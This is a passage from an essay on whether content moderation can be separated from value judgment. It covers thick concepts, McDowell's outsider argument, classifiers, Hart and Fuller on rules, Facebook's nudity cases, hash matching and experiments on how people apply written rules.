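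Content rules mostly prohibit things, so their thick terms are mostly negative, and people find the evaluation in negative terms hardest to cancel. The nearest test of policy vocabulary is the 2024 study of "discriminatory", in which 1,019 people rated sentences such as "The corporation's policy is discriminatory but it is not morally wrong". That sentence scored 6.02 on the same nine-point scale, while comparable sentences with "selective", "preferential" or "differential" all scored below 4.6. However, the "discriminatory" sentence about a person's behaviour scored only 5.05, almost exactly the midpoint. Willemsen and colleagues conclude that "discriminatory" no longer has a purely descriptive use, but the 5.05 score doesn't support so strong a claim.

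They also traced the history of the noun "discrimination". In the early nineteenth century, Americans wrote of "nice" or "careful" discrimination, meaning good judgment. "Unjust discrimination" became common from the 1860s, but by the 1930s it was in decline while "racial discrimination" spread. The researchers think writers dropped "unjust" once the noun alone implied condemnation, although a change in subject matter may explain part of the shift. Either way, a rule can become more evaluative over the years without anyone editing it.

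These experiments left out words tied to religion or sexual morality, because many speakers reject the values behind them. People who see nothing admirable in sexual restraint hesitate to say that Isolde is chaste, to deny it, or even to ask whether she is. If praise were simply part of what "chaste" entails, people should be able to deny that Isolde is chaste without endorsing that evaluation. Some philosophers conclude that speakers take the evaluation for granted. An evaluation taken for granted would also be hard to cancel, so high contradiction ratings do not rule this theory out. For the same reason, a reviewer who rejects the morality behind "lewd" may be uncomfortable marking a post "not lewd", even though that decision leaves the post up.

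The experiments show that speakers hear criticism in these words. But whether enforcement requires value judgment depends on whether a person has to make one to tell which cases a word covers. A word can express criticism and still be applied without a value judgment. If a town despised jaywalkers so much that "jaywalker" became an insult, anyone could still identify one by watching where people crossed the road.

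### McDowell's outsider

The main argument that thick words are unlike "jaywalker" comes from remarks that John McDowell published in 1981. Philosophers usually call it the disentangling argument or, more accurately, the anti-disentangling argument. It has two premises:

1. Suppose that an evaluative concept splits into a non-evaluative description, which covers exactly the same cases, and an attitude towards those cases. Then a person could learn which cases the concept covers without understanding its evaluative point.
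2. Nobody could learn this without understanding the evaluative point.

It follows that the concept does not split in this way.

McDowell asks us to imagine an outsider to a community that shares some moral outlook. On the invented platform, the outsider would be a new reviewer who does not understand what people mind about being degraded. He watches experienced reviewers remove a caption about scrubbing floors, a cartoon of a Veltan on a lead and a job advertisement that says "Veltans need not apply for the office". They leave up a news report on cleaners' wages. He can see every word and image in these posts, but according to the second premise he could not reliably predict what the others would do with the next one.

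Cruelty is the usual example. *Shapelessness in Context*, by Väyrynen, quotes Margaret Little's list of cruel acts, which includes kicking a dog, making fun of someone sensitive and leaving a person off the guest list for a party. Little denies that anyone can say what these acts have in common, and why the pain of a spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty. Simon Kirchin makes the same point about kindness, using the example of a chocolate bar. Refusing to share it with a child may be cruel, refusing in order to protect her teeth may be kind, and sharing it may be kinder still if someone has just hurt her feelings. Such variations can continue indefinitely, so any description of kind acts that doesn't use the concept of kindness will eventually get a case wrong.

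*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) shows that McDowell was writing about evaluation in general, not just thick concepts. He was opposing the view that a value judgment consists of noticing a neutral feature and then taking an attitude to it. Other philosophers turned his remarks into an argument about how to analyse words like "cruel".

The first premise is plausible only if "could" means "could in principle". People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H2O. Similarly, there may be an undiscovered description that fits all and only degrading posts. Competent speakers could not state it, because it is not part of what they mean by "degrading", but an outsider who found it could apply the word correctly. However, finding it might take centuries, or it might run to a million clauses, and in either case it would be no use for training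 reviewers.

The second premise depends heavily on who counts as an outsider. The argument is most convincing when the outsider is someone who cannot imagine what the insiders care about. A reviewer who disagrees with a rule but can imagine the outlook behind it is not an outsider in this sense. When Willner described moderators as putting on another morality, he was describing people who understand values they do not share. So even if the premise is true, it shows only that reviewers must understand the evaluation, which they can do while rejecting it.

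If the policy team has a settled view on a kind of post, such a reviewer predicts what the team would say, and whether he is right is a question of fact. But the Veltan cleaner who teased his own group raised a question the team had never considered, so the reviewer had no verdict to predict. He had to extend someone else's morality to a new case, and two people who understood that morality equally well could have extended it differently.

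### Splitting a word without finding a description

Even if both premises are true, the argument rules out less than many of its supporters believed. It shows that a thick concept is not an attitude plus a description that covers exactly the same cases as the concept. Separabilists hold that the evaluative and descriptive parts are distinct, but they need not claim that the descriptive part covers the same cases. Roberts sorts separabilist analyses by whether they make this claim, and the differences affect how much of the evaluating a policy team could do in advance.

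On Hare's analysis, which is the simplest, "tactful" means roughly that an act has certain non-evaluative features, T, and is good because of them. Hare also held that anyone who calls one act good because it has T must, to be consistent, call every other act with T good. The tactful acts are therefore exactly those with T, and a person with no interest in tact could find them by looking for T. This analysis suits the separation claim best, since the policy team could supply the attitude while a machine looked for T. The analysis is wrong if McDowell's second premise is true.

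Simon Blackburn avoids the argument by letting the attitude affect which cases the word covers. He imagines people who despise fatness and say "fat" with a sneer. They might not use the sneering word for the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti, however large he was, because they admired him too much. The description and the attitude are still separate, but the description alone does not determine who gets called "fat". Roberts adds that this works only if no finite set of principles captures all the exceptions. Otherwise, someone could add those principles to the description, and an outsider could learn the longer version.

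Stephan Burton proposes that calling an act "selfish" means, roughly, that it is bad in a certain way because of how the person puts themselves first in that particular case. Taking a benefit for yourself may be selfish if it could have gone to seven other people, but not if it could have gone to only two. The word's meaning does not include these details, so knowing that selfishness involves putting oneself first is not enough to identify selfish acts. But people may be able to pick out the right instances only if they already understand "selfish", in which case Burton has not fully explained the word.

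Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that a thick word specifies only the general type of feature that makes something good or bad. On their account, "distributively just" means that a distribution is good and has certain properties, which the phrase does not name, that make any distribution with them good. An outsider can learn that the phrase is about distributions, but can't tell which ones are just without knowing which properties make them good. On the same account, a post would be degrading under the platform's rule if it is bad and presents people as inferior in ways that make any such post bad. The platform's guidance for reviewers names one of those ways, which is presenting a group as fit only for menial work, and requires them to remove posts that do this.

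In Elstein and Hurka's analysis, the descriptions of some virtues contain a second evaluation. An act is courageous, roughly, if someone accepts a risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, and the act is good for that reason. Before praising an act as courageous, a person has to know what the risk was for and decide whether it was worth taking. "Gratuitous" has the same structure. A reviewer who used the word purely as a label, without condemning anything, would still have to decide whether a report on unsafe machinery justified a picture of a crushed hand.

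Whether a concept is separable matters less for content policy than whether somebody could list everything it covers. On Elstein and Hurka's analysis, a complete list of the properties that make posts degrading is possible. Compiling it takes value judgments, but an authorised team could in principle make them all before enforcement begins. On Blackburn's analysis, as Roberts develops it, no finite list is complete, so there will always be exceptions that require further value judgments from whoever meets them. Both analyses are separabilist, but only the first would allow reviewers to apply "degrading" without making value judgments of their own.

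Philosophers who reject every such analysis have to explain how one concept can describe and evaluate without having two parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* discusses Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas's proposal that "brutal" is related to "bad" as "red" is to "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but it can't be split into colour and some other ingredient. The comparison is imperfect, because nothing can be both red and yellow all over, while an act can be both brutal and selfish. For a reviewer, the proposal has much the same result as Blackburn's, since it offers no description to apply in place of the word.

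### What degrading posts have in common

McDowell explains the outsider's failure by arguing that evaluative concepts are "shapeless". A concept has a non-evaluative shape if everything it covers is alike in some way that a person could understand without using the concept or making evaluations. "Triangular" has one, since all triangular things have three straight sides. According to the shapelessness thesis, cruel things have nothing relevant in common except being cruel, and the same holds for degrading things.

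The thesis is compatible with supervenience, the principle that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other way. If two posts match in every non-evaluative respect, including who wrote them, who saw them and what happened afterwards, then either both are degrading or neither is. A complete non-evaluative record of every possible post would therefore determine which ones are degrading. But the record might be only an enormous list, with no pattern that would let someone who had read part of it predict the rest.

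This shows only that the thesis could be true. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against it. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is Kirchin's, that the thesis is true for all we know, and he replies that it may also be false for all we know.

Väyrynen's main argument is that shapelessness, even if it is real, has nothing special to do with values. One of his examples is "painful", which is not an evaluative word in the relevant sense. Burns, cramps and migraines are all painful, but it is hard to explain what unites everything painful without using the idea of pain. Biologists' terms for the structures of organisms may be similar. Removing a gene sometimes does not change how a structure develops, because other genes perform the same function, so biologists may be unable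 to define the structure by its underlying processes. If neutral words are shapeless too, the fact that nobody can define "cruel" without using "cruel" is no evidence that people evaluate whenever they apply it.

A word in a content policy can be impossible to define in simpler terms even if it isn't evaluative. If a policy team fails for years to define "harassing" in simpler terms, the obstacle may be a value judgment, or it may be the same difficulty as with "painful". How painful something is depends on both intensity and duration, and the word's meaning does not fix how to weigh a short sharp pain against a long dull one. "Harassing" likewise combines how nasty the messages are with how many arrive. Two reviewers might weigh one vicious message against fifty irritating ones differently because the word is vague, or because one of them thinks people should have to put up with irritation.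 They disagree about values only in the second case.

Another objection is that shapeless words would be impossible to learn. Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), begin with a person who judges that someone was wrong to break a promise, changes his verdict when he learns that breaking it saved a life, and changes it back when he learns that many more people died as a result. New descriptive information changes his mind each time. They argue that words apply to things because of how those things are, and that anyone who learns a word from a limited number of examples and then applies it to new ones must have picked up some pattern. If the examples had nothing in common, competent speakers would have no basis for applying the word to new cases, and nothing would explain why they agree about them.

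In *Shapelessness and predication*, Tsu finds no compelling argument here against shapelessness. One possible reply is that the pattern learners pick up is itself evaluative. A child who has heard adults call several acts cruel may come to see that the people who did them caused suffering without caring enough about it, and "enough" is an evaluation. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that only light and sound reach the child, so something in her brain must turn non-evaluative information into the right verdicts. That is probably true, but it does not follow that anybody could state or teach the pattern. The dispute is partly about whether a process too complicated to put into words counts as a shape.

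### A classifier as the outsider

A classifier, which turns numbers standing for words or pixels into a score, is a process of that kind. Suppose engineers train one on a hundred thousand posts that reviewers marked "degrading" or "not degrading", and its labels on new posts match the policy team's as often as the team members' labels match each other's. The classifier has never been humiliated and has no view on whether humiliation is bad, so it seems to be the outsider McDowell thought impossible.

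The classifier's success on new posts counts against the second premise, even though its labels came from people who understood the evaluation, because McDowell's outsider also learns from such people. As Roberts sets out the argument, the outsider observes the non-evaluative features of cases to which insiders correctly apply the word. Väyrynen describes someone who is told that a term applies to three things and not to three others, and who then has to classify three more. Engineers train and test a classifier in a very similar way.

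How much it counts depends on how different the posts are from those in the training set. McDowell's argument concerns everything the word could cover, whereas a test set usually contains posts much like the training ones. Suppose nearly all the training posts marked as degrading Veltans used contemptuous language. A user then writes: "Veltans are lovely people, so humble. You'd never catch one wanting a desk job." This looks like praise. A reviewer who understands why the rule exists can see that the post presents Veltans as fit only for menial work, even if he has never seen a compliment used this way. The classifier may give it a low score, because contemptuous language was a good predictor of the training labels and this post contains none.

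A failure like this would not prove McDowell right, since engineers could add a few hundred condescending compliments to the training data and the classifier might then handle them well. Human insiders also misjudge unfamiliar cases. But somebody who understood the evaluation would have to notice the gap and label the new examples. If a classifier kept succeeding on kinds of post that its makers had never thought of, there would be strong reason to doubt the second premise. Shapelessness might still hold, because the similarity the classifier found could consist of millions of numerical weights that no person can interpret.

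The classifier also differs from an insider when the labels are wrong. Shapelessness is a claim about the posts that really are degrading, and reviewers can be mistaken about which posts those are. If they have been removing affectionate jokes that Veltans tell about themselves, one of them may come to think this was an error and persuade the others. An ordinary classifier trained on the old labels repeats the error, and a test against more labels from the same reviewers would score the error as correct. The classifier has learned how these reviewers use the word "degrading", even if they use it badly.

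Language models are a less clear example of an outsider. The text they learn from includes people explaining why a remark was degrading, denying that it was, and describing how it felt. A model trained on this text may have learned the evaluative point of calling a remark degrading as well as the pattern of the word's use. If so, its success on new kinds of post is no evidence against McDowell, who never claimed that understanding an evaluation requires sharing it.

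On posts that resemble the training data, the simple classifier can apply "degrading" without anyone making a new value judgment, because the annotators already made those judgments. Version (c) of the separation claim, that every value judgment traces back to an authorised human, is true only if the annotators had the authority to make them. The compliment about humble Veltans is unlike those posts. If a user reports it, a reviewer will have to decide whether it degrades anyone. If no user reports it, it will stay up because its score is low, even though no person has judged that a post like it is acceptable.

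## Replacing evaluative words with observable features

A policy team that doesn't want its reviewers to decide what "degrades" people can take the word out of the rule. The invented platform did this when it banned naming a nationality alongside a listed phrase such as "pick up after". Reddit moderators use keyword filters in much the same way. This approach works only as far as plain words like "vehicle" or "nipple" can settle cases by themselves, which legal philosophers have disputed for decades.

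### Vehicles in the park

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. A judge can deduce the answer from the rule and the facts in core cases, but not in the penumbra. A toy car, for example, shares some features with an ordinary car and lacks others, and the language of the rule doesn't determine which features matter. In such cases, Hart wrote, the person classifying, usually a judge, "must make a decision which is not dictated to him".

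Hart thought that decisions in the penumbra are better or worse according to some idea of what the law ought to be, and he warned against assuming that this idea must be moral. But a park keeper who admits toy cars because children's fun matters more than a little noise has made a value judgment, even if nobody would call it a moral one. On Hart's account, then, version (b) of the separation claim, that applying a given rule needs no value judgment, is true in the core and usually false in the penumbra.

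Hart also described how a judge might avoid the choice. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features (people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, it can propel itself) and treats them as the whole test in every context. This descriptive proxy bans an electric toy car that a child can sit in but allows bicycles. Hart compared deciding this blindly to tossing a penny. He accepted, though, that a judge may have a reason to choose the most obvious meaning, since it can be fairer to punish people only for what an ordinary reader would expect a criminal law to forbid. Hart called this a social policy, "though possibly a bad one". A team that writes a list of phrases so that users know where they stand has adopted a similar policy. Choosing the features requires a value judgment, but the gatekeeper then only has to look for them.

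The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied in the same year that the wording of a rule does not settle even its core cases. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but the rule's purpose is presumably quiet or the safety of walkers, and a monument threatens neither. Fuller thought people find the case of an ordinary car easy only because they see at once that any sensible purpose would exclude it. If he is right, nobody can apply a rule without some view of what it is for.

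This weakens version (b) less than it seems to. Fuller wanted judges to put themselves in the drafters' position and work out what the drafters thought ought to happen. That is a question of fact, just as it is when a content reviewer works out a policy team's settled view. The judge or reviewer has to make a value judgment when the drafters had no view, or had several purposes that now conflict.

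Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the truck a poor example because some people would deny that a thing fixed to a pedestal is still a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's cases, a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The law's text covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket, while its purpose, to stop people using the station as lodgings, suggests the opposite.

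Schauer argues that such examples undermine Fuller's own theory of language. They are troubling only because the passenger really is asleep and the truck really is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the rule prohibited it. So words have meaning apart from the purpose of the rule that contains them, and following that meaning sometimes leads to the wrong result.

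Finding out what a text covers is therefore a different task from deciding whether to follow it when the result is bad. Only the second task has to involve a value judgment, and an institution can make that judgment once for all its staff by telling them to follow the text. Legal systems differ on whether to follow the text in such cases. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although judges on both sides agreed that the statute on wills, read literally, gave him the property. According to Schauer, Hart later conceded that a legal system could define a rule's core by purpose rather than language.

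Careful drafting can't remove every doubt about language either. Some rules have hardly any core of clear cases, such as one requiring a court to act in the "best interests" of a child. Even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected turns up, a possibility the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. His contemporary J. L. Austin imagined a bird that met every test for being a goldfinch and then exploded. Facebook's nudity rule covered images of "real nude adults", a phrase that seemed precise until software could produce convincing photographs of people who don't exist. Whoever decides whether such a picture shows a "real" adult is answering a question the drafters may never have considered.

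### Following a rule when it gives the wrong answer

The justification for a restaurant's "No dogs" sign is that dogs often annoy diners, but the sign is over-inclusive, because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it admits a badly behaved monkey. Schauer's general theory of rules, set out in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), starts from mismatches like these. According to a review of the book by the philosopher DeCew, Schauer treats them as raising the question of whether to revise the generalisation or keep it, rather than as defects. People often keep it. The generalisation then becomes entrenched, meaning it controls decisions even in cases where it conflicts with its justification.

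Without entrenchment, a "no dogs" sign would have little effect. A waiter who admitted every dog that seemed unlikely to annoy anyone would be enforcing a ban on annoyance, and would have to decide for each animal how much barking is too much. According to Schauer, we must sometimes accept bad results if we refuse to let judges, bureaucrats or police officers change a rule's language to reach what they think, "perhaps mistakenly", is the best outcome. People who want to stop reviewers from imposing their own morals on users have the same reason to accept some bad removals.

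The list of phrases about Veltans makes both kinds of error. It deletes a union leaflet that reads "Veltans pick up after this whole city and deserve a raise", and it misses the compliment about humble Veltans who would never want a desk job. The policy team could predict both errors before using the list and decide whether to tolerate them.

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A rule settles the details beforehand, while a standard, such as "drive prudently", leaves them to whoever applies it. In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) compare the two by their "fit", the degree to which a norm covers all and only the actions its makers want to regulate. Canadian criminal law defines assault as intentional touching without consent, which fits badly because it covers an unsolicited hug. Canada's law on hate speech forbids wilfully promoting hatred against an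 identifiable group. Chiao and Harel think everyone can give examples of such speech, but that explaining what the examples have in common is difficult, perhaps impossible.

Chiao and Harel also draw on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's argument about when a precise rule is worth writing. If a kind of case is rare, it takes less work to decide each one as it arises. If it is common, writing a rule in advance saves more work later. Users upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so Chiao and Harel conclude that the volume of online speech justifies putting a lot of work into detailed rules. This is a strong argument for looking for proxies, but it doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. A platform could work hard on drafting and still find no description that separates affectionate jokes from contemptuous ones, or reach no agreement on whether to treat them differently.

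### Nipples, breast cancer and a war photograph

Nudity rules look ideal for this method because their drafters can name body parts. Facebook said it restricted adult nudity because some people may be sensitive to such images and because the restriction helps prevent the sharing of non-consensual or underage ones. Offensiveness and lack of consent are not reliably visible in a photograph, so its standard defined nudity partly by a feature that is, "uncovered female nipples".

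In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink picture on Instagram for a breast cancer campaign. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post. The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta) and later to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its moderation decisions. After the Board took the case, Facebook restored the post in December and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The Board still overturned the removal on January 28, 2021, according to Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

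The proxy worked, since the image did show nipples, but the company's systems missed an exception. The standard allowed nudity that a user posted "to raise awareness about a cause or for educational or medical reasons", and it listed breast cancer awareness as an example. The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* found that the post fell squarely within this exception, and Facebook agreed. The systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. A reviewer who read Portuguese could have applied the exception here without making a value judgment, so the case is evidence that the software read the text badly.

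The case does raise a problem for version (c), which holds that an observer can trace every value judgment in the outcome to an authorised human. The written policy protected cancer campaigns, but the classifier in effect enforced a ban on female nipples without that exception. Facebook wanted the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a program had reached it. The Board thought the method mattered and wrote that when removal is fully automated, policies are "essentially embedded into code and may be considered inseparable from it". That overstates the point, since Facebook could compare the classifier's result with the written standard and call it an error. But Facebook noticed this error only when the Board took up the case, and by then the campaign month was over.

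The choice of proxy was also a value judgment. The Board found that because the rule treated male and female nipples differently, inaccurate automation would disproportionately restrict women's expression. To enforce the rule, a classifier has to estimate whether the chest in a picture is a woman's. That is a descriptive question, but someone first had to decide that the rule should depend on the answer.

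Exceptions for worthy purposes bring value judgment back into individual decisions. Suppose a lingerie company posts a topless model wearing a pink ribbon, with the caption "Check yourself this October". The picture does remind people about breast cancer, but a reviewer still has to decide whether the reminder justifies the picture or is an excuse for it. The word "gratuitous" causes the same difficulty. "Medical" and "breast cancer" are mostly descriptive. "Educational" is less so, because people tend not to call material educational if they consider it worthless. The Board was applying the standard as it stood in 2020 and early 2021, but a later Oversight Board decision on another wrongly removed breast cancer post still refers to an allowance for raising awareness or educating users. According to that decision, Meta also declined, after assessing feasibility, to guarantee human review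 when users appeal against automated removals under the nudity standard.

Facebook's removal of the "Napalm Girl" photograph in 2016 led to a much more evaluative exception. The picture, taken in Vietnam in 1972, shows nine-year-old Phan Thi Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack. The Norwegian writer Tom Egeland included it in a Facebook post about photographs that changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it, and did so again when Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it in protest. The company was using a child's visible nudity as a proxy for sexual exploitation. It at first defended the removal by explaining how hard it was to allow a picture of a naked child in one instance and not in others.

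That defence states Schauer's argument for entrenchment well. Reviewers who are allowed to ask whether a picture of a naked child is important enough to keep will sometimes answer wrongly, and the results could be terrible. After worldwide criticism, Facebook nevertheless restored the photograph, citing its historical importance. In October 2016 the company announced that it would begin to allow more material that people considered newsworthy, significant or important to the public interest, even if it otherwise broke the rules. A reviewer cannot see any of those qualities in a picture. A photograph of a naked child fleeing a bombing last week has no established historical importance yet, so the reviewer has to judge how much the public needs to see it.

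Facebook also promised to let people share this photograph in future. An exception for a single named image needs no evaluative word, because the company decides once that the picture is worth keeping and the enforcement system only has to recognise it.

### Matching against a list of known files

Recognising a known picture is the best case for separating enforcement from value judgment. Companies do it with hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, an exact (or cryptographic) hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Identical files always produce the same string, and the chance that two different files will do so by accident is negligible. A platform can keep a list of the hashes of banned files and block any upload whose hash is on it. Two people who agree on the list and on the contents of the file have no grounds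 to disagree about whether the file matches, so version (b) is true of the match.

However, exact matching is easy to defeat. If someone changes a single pixel, about half of the ones and zeros change too. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when pictures look similar. A simple kind works as follows:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares.
2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
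3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others.
4. Compare the resulting 64 digits with those of a listed picture, and count the places where they differ.

The code for a compressed or slightly resized copy might differ from the original's in two or three places, while the codes for two unrelated pictures might differ in about thirty. Practical systems, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ, are more elaborate, but they also measure how far apart two codes are.

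Somebody has to choose the greatest distance that counts as a match. A limit of three digits may miss a cropped copy, while a limit of twelve will catch more altered copies but also more innocent pictures with a similar arrangement of light and dark. As with a classifier's threshold, the right limit depends on how bad it is to miss a copy and how bad it is to block a family photograph. Once an authorised person has set the limit, counting the differing digits is as mechanical as checking for an exact match.

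Compiling the list takes more judgment. For child sexual abuse material, analysts look at each image and decide whether it qualifies, and even experienced people differ, as the twelve Facebook employees in Willner's account did. Matching also repeats mistakes in the list. In 2022 the Oversight Board dealt with a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating someone, which Meta had added to a bank of banned images because of a reviewer's mistake. The company's systems then removed copies that other people had posted. The systems may have matched every copy accurately, but 98% of the 215 users who appealed succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

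Hash matching also assumes that the post surrounding a file doesn't matter. That is reasonable for images of child abuse, since hardly any caption could make it acceptable to publish one. It is much less reasonable for a terrorist group's recruitment video, which a supporter may post as propaganda and a journalist may post as evidence. The video's hash is the same in both posts, so a company that removes every match without having a person read the post has judged that stopping the supporter justifies removing the journalist's post. Hash matching therefore separates enforcement from value judgment most cleanly where people agree most widely that a file is unacceptable in any setting. The Oversight Board accepted that automation may be necessary to remove child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images quickly, but it still wanted internal audits and appeals to a human.

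### Whether people keep to the text

Even a plainly worded rule will not keep value judgments out of enforcement if the people who apply it read their morals into it. The most detailed experiments on this are in *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues, 2023). Across six studies, 2,473 people judged whether somebody had broken written rules.

The opening study varied whether a rule's purpose was good or evil. In one story, a king introduces a speed limit of 30 km/h, either to improve road safety or to amuse himself at his subjects' expense. The participants, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland, read about people who broke the rule's text, its purpose, both or neither, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each had violated the rule. When the purpose was good, people who kept to the text but defeated the purpose scored 3.96, against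 1.62 for people who respected both. When the purpose was evil, the corresponding scores were 2.30 and 1.83, and the effect of defeating the purpose was not statistically significant. If participants had only been working out what the rule-maker wanted, evil purposes should have affected the ratings as much as good ones.

Another study, with 168 students, kept the rules' purposes benevolent and varied whether the person breaking the rule was blameworthy for something irrelevant to it. In one story, a blind person takes a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs. In one version the dog's owner looks after it properly, and in the other he is cruel to it, carrying it in an uncomfortable carrier after surgery. Across four such stories in which somebody broke a rule's text but not its purpose, the violation score was 2.60 for decent people and 4.37 for blameworthy ones. The restaurant's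 rule bans dogs however their owners treat them, so its text doesn't justify the difference.

However, participants may have called the cruel owner a rule-breaker because they had no other way to criticise him. To check this, the researchers asked 213 online workers to rate the person's morality separately from the violation. Blameworthiness still affected the violation ratings, but in cases where only the text was broken the gap shrank to 4.74 against 4.06. Across all the cases, the text accounted for about 5% of the variation in violation ratings and blameworthiness for about 0.2%. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that the effect is genuine. That seems right, but the smaller gap also suggests that some participants in the earlier study were using the violation rating to express moral criticism, although the two samples differed in other ways too.

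In a fourth study, 359 people had to either answer within four seconds or wait at least fifteen before answering. The study used everyday rules, such as a ban on shoes in a flat, meant to keep the carpets clean.

| What the person did | Share who saw a violation, answering within 4 seconds | Share who saw a violation, after at least 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke the text and the purpose | 94% | 96% |
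| Broke only the text | 52% | 67% |
| Broke only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Broke neither | 7% | 6% |

Extra time made little difference when a rule's text and purpose agreed. When they conflicted, people with more time followed the text more often, though about a third of them still excused somebody who had plainly violated it. But participants who had to wait also saw the story and the rule again and had to explain their answers in writing, and either of these could have drawn their attention to the wording.

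Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the enforcement of rules will depend more on the enforcer's morals in front-line work, where time is short. It is uncertain whether this applies to content review. A reviewer who makes a thousand decisions in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each. That is longer than the minimum wait in the experiment, but it includes the time he spends looking at the post. Showing reviewers the rule on the screen and giving them a box for their reasons may matter as much as slowing the queue.

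People also read a rule less literally when its purpose was obvious. In a study of 404 people, participants read about a headmaster who bans phones in class and Jill, who texts her friends from a smartwatch. When the rule's purpose was easy to guess, such as making pupils pay attention, characters who defeated only the purpose scored slightly higher on a four-point scale than characters who broke only the text (about 2.8 against 2.6). When the purpose was obscure, such as reducing envy over accessories, the order reversed (about 2.6 against 3.3). Whether the character knew the purpose made no detectable difference. A sixth study, with 1,204 people, found the same pattern, and participants were again more literal after a delay. A platform that explains the aim of each rule to its reviewers may therefore encourage them to depart from the wording.

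Other conditions also lead people to apply rules more literally. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), a survey experiment by Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues at fifteen sites in different countries found a widespread tendency to follow a rule's letter over its spirit. The tendency varied markedly in strength because moral appraisals had more influence in some places than in others. Legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to disregard their moral view of the act. In a further experiment, players became more literal when they had an incentive to give the same answer as a partner but could not communicate. Hannikainen and colleagues explain that when people disagree about morals, the literal meaning is an obvious answer to agree on. A company that scores reviewers on how often they match their colleagues creates a similar incentive, and might get more literal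 decisions without changing the policy's wording.

Flanagan and colleagues think their results challenge the positivist view, which Hart held, that law and morality are conceptually distinct. But the participants were mostly untrained people judging short stories in English, with nothing at stake, and although morals influenced their answers, this does not show that answering required moral judgment. Anyone can verify that a guide dog is a dog without making a moral judgment. In the terms Ward uses for science, the experiments show that values caused decisions, while version (b) concerns what is needed to justify a decision. The results matter more for a company that relies on human reviewers to keep value judgment out, since reviewers can still bring it in when applying a plain rule. A program that matches strings cannot do this, though a language model trained on human verdicts might.

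### Paying for the judgment in advance

A descriptive proxy can take the value judgment out of single decisions, because the policy team has already made it by choosing the feature. The program deletes the union leaflet without judging whether it degrades Veltans. The team decided that deleting some harmless posts was acceptable for the sake of a rule that treats everyone alike. If the team had the authority to decide this, version (c) is satisfied as well.

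When users complain about the leaflet, the team has to avoid repairing the rule with another evaluative term. If it permitted posts that use a listed phrase "in support of" Veltans, reviewers would have to decide whether a condescending compliment counts as support. It could instead exempt posts by registered trade unions, since a clerk could check registration. That would restore the leaflet, but a similar post by an individual cleaner would still be removed. Each descriptive exception keeps the judgment with the policy team but replaces one error with another. Evaluative exceptions may produce fewer bad results, but they return part of the judgment to reviewers.

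The team can accept only the errors it knows about. Wrongly deleted posts lead to appeals, if the platform allows them, but an insult that the list misses may leave no record. Judgments made in advance can also go out of date. Chiao and Harel argue that breaches of a norm have some value, because people deciding whether to punish them have to reconsider whether they still want the norm. Blocking the speech beforehand, they argue, removes that occasion. Suppose Veltan cleaners adopt "We pick up after you" as the slogan of a strike. If the program deletes every post in which they use the slogan with their group's name, few people outside the group will see the phrase used with pride, and the policy team may never learn that its meaning has changed.

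## Judging that a feature is present and judging that a rule is broken

A program can find a listed phrase or a known file without help. Most features that rules mention are less exact, so people have to judge whether they are present, such as whether a skirt is short or a comment is obscene. A company can still try to keep value judgment out of this work by having annotators report only the features they see and having a program mark any post with a forbidden feature as breaking the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this method recorded more violations than asking people directly whether the rule was broken.

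### Four invented codes

The researchers wrote four short codes, each based on real examples of its kind. An item breaks a code if it has any of three features.

| Code | Forbidden features |
|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| Meals, for a school | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
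| Pets, for a block of flats | A dog that is large, not well groomed, or appears aggressive |
| Comments, for an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

Balagopalan and colleagues avoided features that depend on someone's intentions or require expert knowledge. They left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code, for instance, because they wanted features that a model could plausibly learn to recognise. Several of the remaining features are matters of degree, such as whether a dog counts as large.

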